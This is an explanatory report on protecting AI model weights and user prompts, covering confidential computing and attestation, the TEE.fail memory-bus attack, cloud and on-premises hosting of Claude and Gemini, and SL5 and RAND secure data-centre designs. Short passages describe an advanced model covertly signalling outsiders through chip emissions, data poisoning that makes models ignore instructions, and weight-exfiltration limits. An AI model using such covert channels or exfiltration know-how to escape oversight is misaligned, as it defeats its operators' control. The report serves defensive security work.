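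Getting a new attestation takes about two seconds, but the user's software can reuse it for five minutes. Spread over 200 requests, this adds about 11 milliseconds to each. Running the same service in confidential mode increased time to first token by a median of 6.7%, and by as much as 29% for very short prompts, which the model processes quickly.

The prototype falls short of the design. The relay and a reproducible build don't exist yet, although the paper's comparison table lists OpenPcc as fully providing both. The prototype accepts processors that Intel's service reports as out of date, which may lack security fixes. For the prototype, the paper describes only one check on the virtual machine's own software, a hash of its firmware (the code that runs first at start-up), so it's unclear whether a modified serving program would fail verification.

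The table's scores for other companies aren't reliable either. It credits Google with separating the operator from the party that vouches for the hardware, but the text criticises Google for failing to do so. It marks Anthropic's design as lacking attestation, although the design is based on attestation.

OpenPcc also deletes the KV cache after every request. This protects privacy, because a stolen cache can reveal the prompt, but coding agents rely on the cache at every turn and would need much more computation without it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design allows for stored prompt data, which a provider could encrypt and keep between turns, but the user then has to trust the provider to delete it later.

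### How far providers have adopted it

By the end of 2025, Apple, Google and Meta were all running confidential services, but only for particular features, not their main chatbots. Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for some Pixel phone features. According to *OpenPcc*, Google has published neither the service's source code nor its finished programs.

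In 2025, Anthropic said its work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict what products might result. A year later, *OpenPcc* described Anthropic's contribution as a high-level overview with no system that others could deploy. While fighting a court order to hand over 20 million user conversations in a copyright case, OpenAI said its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI can't read them. Neither company has published anything showing that ordinary conversations with Claude or ChatGPT had such protections by late 2026.

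One likely reason is that a provider that can't read prompts is much less able to catch misuse. It can run automatic classifiers inside the TEE, as Meta does to check the summaries its system writes. But a person usually has to read the conversation to investigate a serious case. OpenAI proposes passing only the most serious cases to a small team of vetted reviewers. Users would then have to trust OpenAI not to widen the definition of "serious", unless the rule is part of the attested software and outsiders can see when it changes.

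### Which model is answering?

In this design, customers can't use attestation to check which model they are talking to. The hash covers the loader, and the same loader can run many models. A provider could replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, and the attestation would look the same.

The loader could fix this by computing a hash of the weights and including it in the signed document, as OpenPcc already does with the server's public key. For an open-weight model, a customer could compare that hash with the published file's, provided the server uses the weights in the same format. Customers of a closed model have no file to compare it with, but they could still tell whether the weights had changed since yesterday or matched those an independent evaluator had tested.

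Customers can also test a model from outside, using a method that Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). A customer sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a known genuine copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Comparing single answers isn't enough, because a model normally gives different answers to the same prompt.

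The test measures how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets. If the provider's answers resemble each other noticeably more than they resemble the genuine model's, the models probably differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best version caught a typical altered model about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

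A difference doesn't prove cheating, because the provider may have compressed the weights to save money or made a mistake in its software. The test also needs genuine answers for comparison. Outsiders can't produce these for a closed model, though they can save old answers and look for changes. Unlike attestation, the test needs no special hardware or help from the provider. But it covers only the answers it samples, and a provider that recognised the test prompts could send them to the right model.

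### Physical attacks on TEEs

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. The attacker needs physical access to the server to connect a device between the processor and its memory. The researchers estimated that a hobbyist could build the equipment for less than $1,000.

The device reads only encrypted data, but these processors encrypt the same value at the same memory location in the same way every time, so an observer can learn to recognise some values from the patterns. SecurityWeek reports that two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the current DDR5. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could extract private signing keys even with AMD's newer protection against such attacks turned on.

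Stolen signing keys undermine attestation. An attacker with the right key could sign a statement that an unprotected machine is a genuine TEE running approved software. A key service that accepted the statement would send the machine the key that decrypts the weights, and a user's device would send it prompts. Nvidia's confidential mode for GPUs relies on the processor's TEE, and the researchers showed that their attack also breaks GPU attestation.

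AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of its technology. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and noted that software defences would probably be expensive.

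The chip makers' position is consistent, but it excludes an attacker that many customers care about, the company that runs the data centre. That company always has physical access to the servers, and TEEs are sold in large part to keep it from reading the data. The exclusion matters even more when a provider runs its model on machines in a customer's building. It also conflicts with RAND's advice to use TEEs that protect against physical attacks for SL4 and SL5.

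The attack is harder to use against weights in a well-guarded data centre, because the attacker has to get inside and tamper with a server unnoticed. But if the key service accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, an attacker could buy one, extract its signing key at home and use it to request the weights. The key service can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of those the provider knows are in its own data centres.

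Users' data are harder to protect, because users can't guard the building themselves. Apple tries to make tampering hard to hide and less useful. It says it X-rays and photographs its servers' circuit boards during manufacture and inspects samples again after installation. If someone does compromise a server, the relay makes it hard for them to target a particular person's requests.

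## Running closed models on cloud partners' and customers' machines

Many closed models run on machines that don't belong to their provider. The provider may rent servers from a cloud company and operate the model there itself, let the cloud company operate it, or install it in a customer's building. A provider that runs a model on its own machines can keep others from copying the weights, see what users ask, update the model and switch it off. It may lose some of these powers when the model runs on someone else's machines.

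### Claude on Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude in two ways. Bedrock is AWS's own service, which offers models from many companies. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's service, but AWS handles logins and billing. Both generally run on AWS's machines, but the two companies divide the work differently for each service. The table is based on Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*.

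| | Claude Platform on AWS | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the serving software | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who processes prompts and answers | Anthropic | AWS |
| Who limits how much customers can use | Anthropic | AWS |
| When new features arrive | Usually the same day as on Anthropic's own API | On AWS's schedule |

Anthropic gives AWS a copy of Claude to run on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model it receives into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates, with one account per provider in each region. Model providers have no access to these accounts, so Anthropic can't see the logs, customers' prompts or Claude's answers, and it depends on AWS to guard that copy of the weights.

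Many customers choose Bedrock because they already trust AWS with their data, as a bank might, and can use Claude there without having to trust Anthropic as well. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to regain some visibility into how customers used its models on Bedrock. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 there on condition that customers let AWS send their prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and whose staff could read some of them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack on models this capable. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, replied that the condition defeated the whole purpose of Bedrock. Some healthcare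 customers had a legal agreement that let AWS handle patient records, but no such agreement with Anthropic.

AWS has since taken over the reviewing. AWS's *Data retention*, in a version from October 2026, states that AWS keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days and that its staff may review them. None of this data goes to Anthropic. This arrangement keeps customers' data with one company and still allows a person to investigate misuse, but Anthropic must rely on another company's reviewers. If someone splits a harmful project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, neither company sees all of it. Retention isn't required for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

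### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including "corporate espionage teams". In November 2025, when Microsoft joined Amazon and Google in offering Claude, a critic argued on an online forum that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise.

The critic argued that because customers can use Claude in many of the three companies' cloud regions, the weights must be in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of the companies could order staff to open a server and alter the building's entry records. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights. Anthropic and Pattern Labs had described in a paper what it would take to prevent this, which the critic took as a sign that existing data centres didn't yet do it. All three companies also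 compete in AI, which gives them an unusually strong motive to steal the weights.

The critic's complaint was that a security policy should hold as written, not that Anthropic was reckless. The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would consider a theft worth attempting within a year at around 6%.

An Anthropic employee answered that the policy exempted this threat. The policy excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have "persistent access" to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The employee counted people at partner companies as insiders. The critic, and everyone the critic had consulted outside Anthropic, had understood the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the exemption would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people if "insiders" included everyone at the cloud companies with access to the relevant machines.

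The employee then narrowed the claim, saying that the exemption was meant for people with authorised access to the weights themselves and that they didn't know why the policy had been worded more broadly. Anthropic still had to stop attacks by cloud staff who had physical access to the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and the employee's impression was that it was well protected against them. Anthropic's deputy head of information security wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, without exceptions, but couldn't discuss particular partners.

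The narrower reading seems more sensible, but it gives up the original defence. If the exemption doesn't cover a data-centre technician acting on an executive's orders, Anthropic complied with its policy only if that technician would have failed. Another participant thought the technician would have failed, because AWS's servers use a design called Nitro that prevents AWS staff from logging in and reading customers' data, and an outside security firm's review of it had found no gaps. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of finding a way in. Blocking logins doesn't necessarily stop somebody who attaches a device to the memory.

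Outsiders can't determine whether a cloud partner could steal Anthropic's model weights without knowing how the partner protects them while the model is running, who has authorised access, and who keeps the door records and camera footage. If the cloud company keeps the only records, Anthropic may not be able to check either. Publishing these details would help attackers, but an independent auditor could examine them in confidence. The best reason to doubt that a cloud company will steal a model is that it would risk criminal charges and the trust of all its other customers for something that will be out of date in a year.

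### Why some customers want the model in their own building

Cloud hosting doesn't suit every customer. A hospital or bank may have to keep certain records on its own premises or in its own country. A factory may need answers faster than a distant data centre can send them. Some sites, such as ships and classified military networks, have no reliable internet connection or are deliberately kept offline. These customers can run an open-weight model, but they then give up whatever advantage the best closed models have.

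NVIDIA's *Introduction* to a 2026 design for such installations adds cost to the list. Customers of a hosted model usually pay for each token, so their bills rise with use and are hard to predict. A customer's own server costs about the same whether it is busy or idle. At the $2 per GPU per hour that DeepSeek assumed, a machine with eight GPUs would cost about $140,000 a year. That can be cheap for a company that keeps the machine busy all day, but it is expensive for one that uses it only during working hours, because a private server can't fill its idle hours with other customers' requests as a hosted service can.

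### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's design is a reference architecture, a tested blueprint that other companies can build from. It aims to let a customer run a closed model without being able to copy it or having to show the provider any data. It uses a confidential virtual machine, the kind of isolated, attested environment that Anthropic and Pattern Labs describe, and protects both the processor's memory and the GPU.

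The isolated machine gets the weights much as it does in Anthropic's design, but the parties divide the work differently. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the software, encrypts the weights, and writes rules for when a machine may receive the decryption key. The provider then puts the key and the rules in a key manager on the customer's premises. The server operator starts the isolated machine, and the key manager releases the key if the machine's attestation satisfies the rules.

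NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party some jobs and denies it access to other parties' secrets. The main entries are these:

| Party | What the others trust it to do | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and protect the model | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Decide what data goes in and what the service may record | Readable weights or the key |
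| Operator of the servers | Keep the machines running and start them correctly | Readable weights, the key or the contents of memory |
| Key-release authority | Apply the provider's rules and record each release | Control of the servers, by default |
| Application developer | Handle prompts, permissions and logging as the customer requires | Readable weights or the provider's keys |

One company can fill several of these roles. A large bank might own the data, operate the servers and write the application. The key-release authority matters most for protecting the weights because, according to NVIDIA, the design doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the key or attestation system. If the bank's staff also run the key manager, the provider has to trust the bank not to tamper with it. An independent company could run it instead. Fortanix, whose software NVIDIA has tested with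 the design, sells a key manager as an online service and for installation on the customer's site.

The customer also has to trust the software that the provider puts in the isolated machine. NVIDIA warns that the design can't protect data if that software is malicious, or if the software that runs the model has flaws. To limit the damage, the customer can control where the isolated machine sends data, just as Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its weights. This helps keep the customer's prompts from leaking.

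A more serious weakness for the provider is that NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. The owner of the infrastructure has the machine in its own building, for years if necessary, with nobody watching. In a post on its developer site, NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by that owner the biggest risk that model providers face. The design should stop a curious administrator, and probably a criminal who breaks into the customer's network, but it gives much less assurance against a customer determined to steal the model.

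### Gemini on a customer's server

Google already sells Gemini for use on customers' own hardware through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC). According to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, Google supplies and manages the software, and all the customer's data stay on the customer's premises.

Google requires the customer to buy a specific Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and give Google its identification numbers. A Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine that regularly sends Google signals over the internet to prove its condition. If these signals stop for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machine shuts down until they resume.

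A provider can usually both control whether its model runs and see what customers ask it. Under this arrangement, Google can confirm that the server is running approved software, and can presumably stop the model by refusing to accept the signals, but it can't see what the customer is asking. It therefore wouldn't know if the customer used Gemini to write malware.

Google lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for this service, although SiliconANGLE (2025) reported support for both Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google launched Gemini on Distributed Cloud in August 2025. Google doesn't explain the narrower choice, but putting a smaller, older model on customers' servers limits what a thief could gain. The hardware also limits model size. Each installation is a single server whose eight GPUs have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so it couldn't hold a model with several terabytes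 of weights, as Anthropic has described its own.

Registering each server should stop an attacker from requesting the weights with a signing key taken from another processor, but it doesn't help if the attacker is the registered customer. The certified server has Intel processors and DDR5 memory, the kind of hardware TEE.fail attacked. A customer still might not be able to extract Gemini's weights, because Google may have added its own protections.

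### Privacy without moving the model

A customer that cares mainly about who can read its prompts may not need a server of its own. The Canadian company Cohere offers a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted, that is supposed to hide prompts even from Cohere. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that the customer's software checks an isolated machine's attestation and then encrypts each request so that only that machine can decrypt it. The machine generates the keys and never shares them with Cohere. Neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud company that owns the server can read the request in transit or during processing.

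Cohere also publishes the source code of the software inside the isolated machine, and outsiders can rebuild it to check that it matches what is running. Customers still have to trust Intel, NVIDIA and some unpublished low-level code from the hardware and cloud companies. Cohere lists side channels and attacks that need deep physical access as remaining risks.

This protects the weights better than installing the model in a customer's building, because the customer has no physical access to the machine. Cohere can see misuse no better than Google can, because neither company could read a conversation that an automatic filter had flagged.

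### What the provider gives up

Updates are slower on machines the provider doesn't operate. When users find a way around the safeguards of a model the provider hosts, the provider can change the filters for everyone the same day. Even on Bedrock, new features have to wait for AWS. In a design like NVIDIA's, changing the approved software also means changing the evidence that the key manager accepts, and a cautious customer will want to test the new version before switching. Until the customer switches, people can keep exploiting the weakness, and the provider may not know whether anyone is doing so.

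Physical custody is harder to replace than speed. A provider can remotely switch off a model in a customer's building, but the encrypted weights remain on the customer's drives. If researchers find a flaw in the processor three years later, the customer can still try to use it to decrypt the weights. The model would be less valuable by then, but any dangerous ability it has might be as valuable as before.

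### Withdrawing access when a site is offline

A provider can easily withdraw a model it hosts itself by refusing requests, but it needs AWS's help to withdraw one from Bedrock. Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all users, citing a US government export control order. InfoQ reports that other Claude models were unaffected. The cutoff worked because AWS's servers were online and AWS was willing to act.

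Before delivering a model to a customer's server, the provider has to build in a way to withdraw it. Withholding the decryption key isn't enough, because the machine needs the key only to load the weights, and a model that is already running can continue without it. Google's 30-minute rule solves this by making continued operation depend on a connection, but it also makes the service less reliable for the customer. If a building loses its internet connection for an afternoon, it loses Gemini too, even though the server is in the building.

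With NVIDIA's design, a key manager on the customer's premises can keep releasing the key after the site disconnects, even if the machine restarts. The provider could set an expiry date in the release rules, but it would then need a clock that the customer couldn't turn back, and somebody would have to visit the site to renew the permission. A hospital or a navy might not accept a model that stops working if that visit is late.

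Google also sells an air-gapped version of Distributed Cloud, which has no outside connection. Google says staff download the software elsewhere and carry it in on a portable drive. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singaporean government agencies among the early customers for Gemini on Distributed Cloud. An air-gapped server can't report to Google every half hour. If a customer refused to give up a model that Google wanted to withdraw, Google could withhold new versions and go to court, but the old version would keep working unless Google had built in an expiry date.

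Anthropic has had a dispute of this kind with the US Department of Defense, which used Claude on classified networks. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, the model ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, which is separate from the public internet, and military staff reached it through software from the data company Palantir. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to decide for itself how to use the model, cancelled a $200 million contract and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

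In April 2026, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it, and no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). It also denied that it could manipulate the deployed model (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, because the government was treating it as a possible saboteur, but the claim fits AWS's description of ordinary Bedrock, where model providers also have no access. By then Anthropic had already won an order against the government in a parallel case in San Francisco, where a federal judge called the government's treatment of the company retaliation (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*).

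The dispute reportedly began when an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir executive what part the company's platform had played in the US operation to capture Venezuela's president. If Anthropic had hosted the model itself, it could have checked its own logs. On the classified network, it could enforce its rules only through the contract and any refusals it had trained into Claude before handing the model over.

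## Data centres designed to withstand state attackers

The US military ran Claude on a classified network with no connection to the public internet. Two designs from 2026 would isolate the most capable AI models in a similar way, to protect them from the intelligence services of the strongest states. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is for companies that develop such models and use them internally, while RAND's design is for data centres that only run finished models.

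### An attacker with a thousand experts

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit named after the top level of RAND's security scale. It wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft that covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The heads of security at several AI companies, including OpenAI, helped with the draft but don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

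The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and can use infrastructure their state has built over decades. Few models would justify that effort, since $1 billion would have paid for training Google's Gemini Ultra about five times, by the figure RAND cites. The theft makes sense mainly for a model the attacker couldn't build at any price, or couldn't build in time.

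Thiergart and colleagues assume a model that can do nearly all of an AI company's research. They expect the company to gain more from using it to develop new models than from selling access to it. Their draft therefore describes a network with no outside connection and no public API. The company's researchers can query the model, but customers can't. A company that also wanted to sell access would have to keep another copy on less isolated machines, where it would be easier to steal.

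### The isolated network and its weight enclaves

The isolated network can extend over several buildings, including an office in another city, connected by encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The weights stay in smaller zones called weight enclaves. An enclave should contain only systems that need direct access to the weights, for example to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Each enclave must fit in one building and have no direct network connection to another enclave. Researchers elsewhere on the isolated network can send the model questions and receive its answers, but they can't open the weight files.

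The chips in an enclave run only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there. AI researchers often work by changing a few lines of code and running the program again, so they would find this rule a serious nuisance. Outside the enclaves, they can still work that way, and the model can run experiments using code it has written, in confined environments with few privileges.

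A physical device limits how much data can leave each enclave, much as Greenblatt proposed. The draft gives no figure for this limit, since it depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft should take. Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company wants a theft to last at least two years:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ (730 × 86,400 s) ≈ 32,000 bytes per second

At four bytes per token, a limit of about 32,000 bytes per second allows about 8,000 tokens per second for the whole enclave, roughly half of what a single eight-GPU node produced in DeepSeek's service. To guard against a thief who compresses the weights sixteenfold, the company would have to lower the limit to 2,000 bytes, or 500 tokens, per second.

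Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the output within the limit. The company can delete the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or combine many results into a summary. It can also have the strong model only plan an experiment and let a weaker model outside the enclave write the code. They concede that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. DeepSeek's public service wouldn't meet that condition. An isolated research laboratory has no customers, but it might run thousands of copies of the model as researchers.

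Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model in several buildings at once. The main difficulty is delay, because machines that train a model together normally combine their results every few seconds. Size is less of a problem, since a full set of adjustments for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, comes to 2 terabytes and fits on a single drive. The draft mentions training with one exchange of drives per day, but calls this speculative.

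### Buildings and staff

The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, without windows where safety codes allow. People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

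Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals, and a capable attacker can sometimes work out from them what the equipment is processing. The rooms therefore need radio shielding, and the racks inside the enclaves need their own. The rack shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels, reducing their power by a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for shielding, which is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to communicate with someone outside.

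It is much easier to include such features in a new building than to add them later. Edouard Harris, of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* in April 2025 that dozens of data centres might be impossible to upgrade. He and his co-author had visited a data centre with former members of US special forces. They also reported that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. They redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the claim, but a state may want to destroy a rival's data centre rather than steal from it.

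The staff are harder to secure than the building. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels by how much access it gives to the models and critical systems. All employees fill in a form based on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the third level, they also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the top two levels, investigators interview them and people who know them, and employees have to give notice of travel. The top level is for custodians of the weights, who face restrictions even after they leave the company. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

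Only top-level staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, one of them a custodian, must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. A spy would therefore have to recruit or deceive a second employee.

### What current chips lack

The draft requires an AI chip to protect its data even if an attacker has taken over the host (the computer that sends the chip its work), tapped the cables between chips or opened the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial chips do not meet this requirement.

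Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host processor's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory and check their code, which leaves them exposed to attacks on the processor such as TEE.fail. The draft proposes that the chip control access to its own memory, so that the host can't override it.

Another gap is that the chip makers exclude physical attacks, even though someone who can probe a chip's computing cores might read the weights there. The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent tampering with the hardware, or at least record it, as another partial remedy. It adds that current confidential computing is typically impractical for large-scale use of models whose weights take up several terabytes, which are the models most worth stealing.

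A hostile host could still steal the weights even if every program on the chip had a valid signature. One approved program might copy numbers from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a second might send results to the host. Each is harmless alone, but the host could use the first to copy the weights into the results and then the second to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

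One possible defence is for the chip's built-in software to check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of those programs can leak data. A company could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be harder for its engineers to write.

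Chip designers need years to add security features, so an AI company has to ask for them before the design is final. A chip meant for a data centre in 2028 may already be too far along to change. The draft lists the availability of suitable chips among its open questions.

### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. It can't consult secret intelligence files as a government can, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how it monitors employees. The draft also doesn't settle how to check foreign citizens and staff in foreign offices to the same standard. One solution is for companies to do classified work for the government and use its clearance system. Following government practice doesn't guarantee security, though. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy,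 notes that foreign states frequently break into high-security government systems too.

Data that enter the isolated network are another risk. A research laboratory constantly needs new text, code and images, and an attacker can plant material in them that gives a model a hidden flaw or makes it ignore its instructions. The draft requires the company to hold all such data in a separate area, screen them before use, and have people review whatever the screening software flags. But according to the draft, no existing method reliably catches the work of a sophisticated attacker.

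They also don't know whether encryption can protect long-distance links between buildings against a state. This question has become more pressing since March. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Daily Sabah. The agency did not say what the discoveries were, so outsiders can't tell whether they affect the devices that the draft requires. A spy could also record encrypted traffic or copy an encrypted drive now and decrypt the data years later.

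The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives real assurance compared with government approval. It probably gives outsiders very little assurance, since the company deciding whether the building is good enough also pays for it and wants to start using it.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities dedicated to running trained models. They would protect the weights, the algorithms and users' data through one-way data links, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly.

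A one-way link, or data diode, is a network connection that can physically carry data in only one direction. An attacker who takes over a firewall can change its rules, but no software can make a data diode send data the other way. Commercial versions can cost more than $100,000, and most are in nuclear power plants and government systems that handle classified information. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 by joining two fibre-optic converters so that light could travel from the first to the second, then covering the second one's transmitter with electrical tape.

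One-way links make communication less reliable because the receiving computer can't ask for lost data to be resent. Story and den Besten found that the standard program netcat completed only about 94% of its transfers over their link. Almost all the losses in their measurements occurred because the receiving program processed incoming data too slowly. They got reliable transfers with better software and settings, so the problem is more an engineering nuisance than a fundamental obstacle.

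If a system has only an inbound data diode, nothing can leave through it, even if an attacker controls every computer inside. A military network can therefore take in less sensitive data without leaking its own. But a data centre that serves distant users also has to send out answers. A second, outbound diode would stop attackers from getting in by that route, but an intruder already inside could use it to send out the weights. The data centre would still need to limit how much data leaves or check what passes through.

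Separation, or partitioning, divides a system into parts that can exchange data only by a few defined routes. The part that receives users' questions, for example, doesn't need to hold the weights, so an attacker who breaks into it shouldn't be able to read them. RAND wants formal verification of the protocols that carry data between these parts. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Engineers might prove, for instance, that no incoming message can make the outbound link transmit data from the part that stores the weights.

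Such proofs are practical only for fairly simple systems, which is one reason RAND recommends minimal, purpose-built components. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that a device built solely to protect weights could be simpler than a general-purpose GPU and so easier to verify. A proof also covers only the behaviour that engineers wrote into the specification, so proving that messages follow the right routes doesn't rule out a chip leaking data through its radio emissions.

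According to RAND, this level of security requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These constraints would be awkward for a commercial service, because providers often revise their serving software to make it faster, and coding agents must constantly exchange data with users' computers. Repairs are also difficult if few people may enter the building. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where a small number of users may accept a slower and less flexible service.

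RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but now says such data centres can be built with proven technology. This claim is hard to reconcile with the chip problems that Thiergart and colleagues describe. A facility that only runs a finished model with fixed software gives attackers fewer opportunities than one where researchers keep introducing new code, so it may manage with weaker chips. However, RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, and nobody can be confident that the parts work together until someone has built such a facility and let skilled attackers try to break in.

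### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are a long way from either design. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that both were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah said Reuters could not verify the report. The rating is a judgement about how well the companies could resist an attack. It isn't a finding that anyone has stolen a model, as Newmoney points out in its Greek account of the story.

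Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both OpenAI and Anthropic and is now research director at IAPS, told the *Financial Times* that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen wants them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and give fewer employees access. Rosen acknowledges that this could slow the development of new models.

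Anthropic largely accepts the criticism about states. In its August 2026 risk report, it conceded that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or against government hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either. The admission is consistent with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover such attackers, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached SL3.

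Newsit reports that OpenAI replied that protecting its models is a top priority and that it uses several layers of defence, some of which involve AI. This description is general enough to fit almost any rating. Anthropic said that protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security and requires cooperation with the government. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more themselves and should be required to.

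AI companies have a strong reason to delay these security measures. A competitor that doesn't isolate its researchers can release its next model sooner, while the benefit of better security is preventing a theft. IAPS adds that much of the harm from a theft falls on the company's country and competitors rather than on the company itself. Companies left to themselves are therefore likely to spend too little on security.

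### People on the inside

A Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express described this pressure at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some staff came away from talks with management believing it cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Employees also modified the isolated environments in which they tested new models, and three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed them for security.

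OpenAI answered that the repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said that in August 2026 OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to improving security. The sources are anonymous and some describe past practice, but an outside test supports part of their account. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the main repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and took steps to prevent similar attacks.

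In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, who is charged with planting it but has not been convicted. According to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In the clearest proven case, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

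These incidents mostly exposed ideas, code and plans, and none involved a confirmed theft of weights. Outbound data limits and locked server rooms can't stop an employee from explaining an algorithm in conversation. RAND lists 44 methods of attack in its separate scale for protecting such knowledge.

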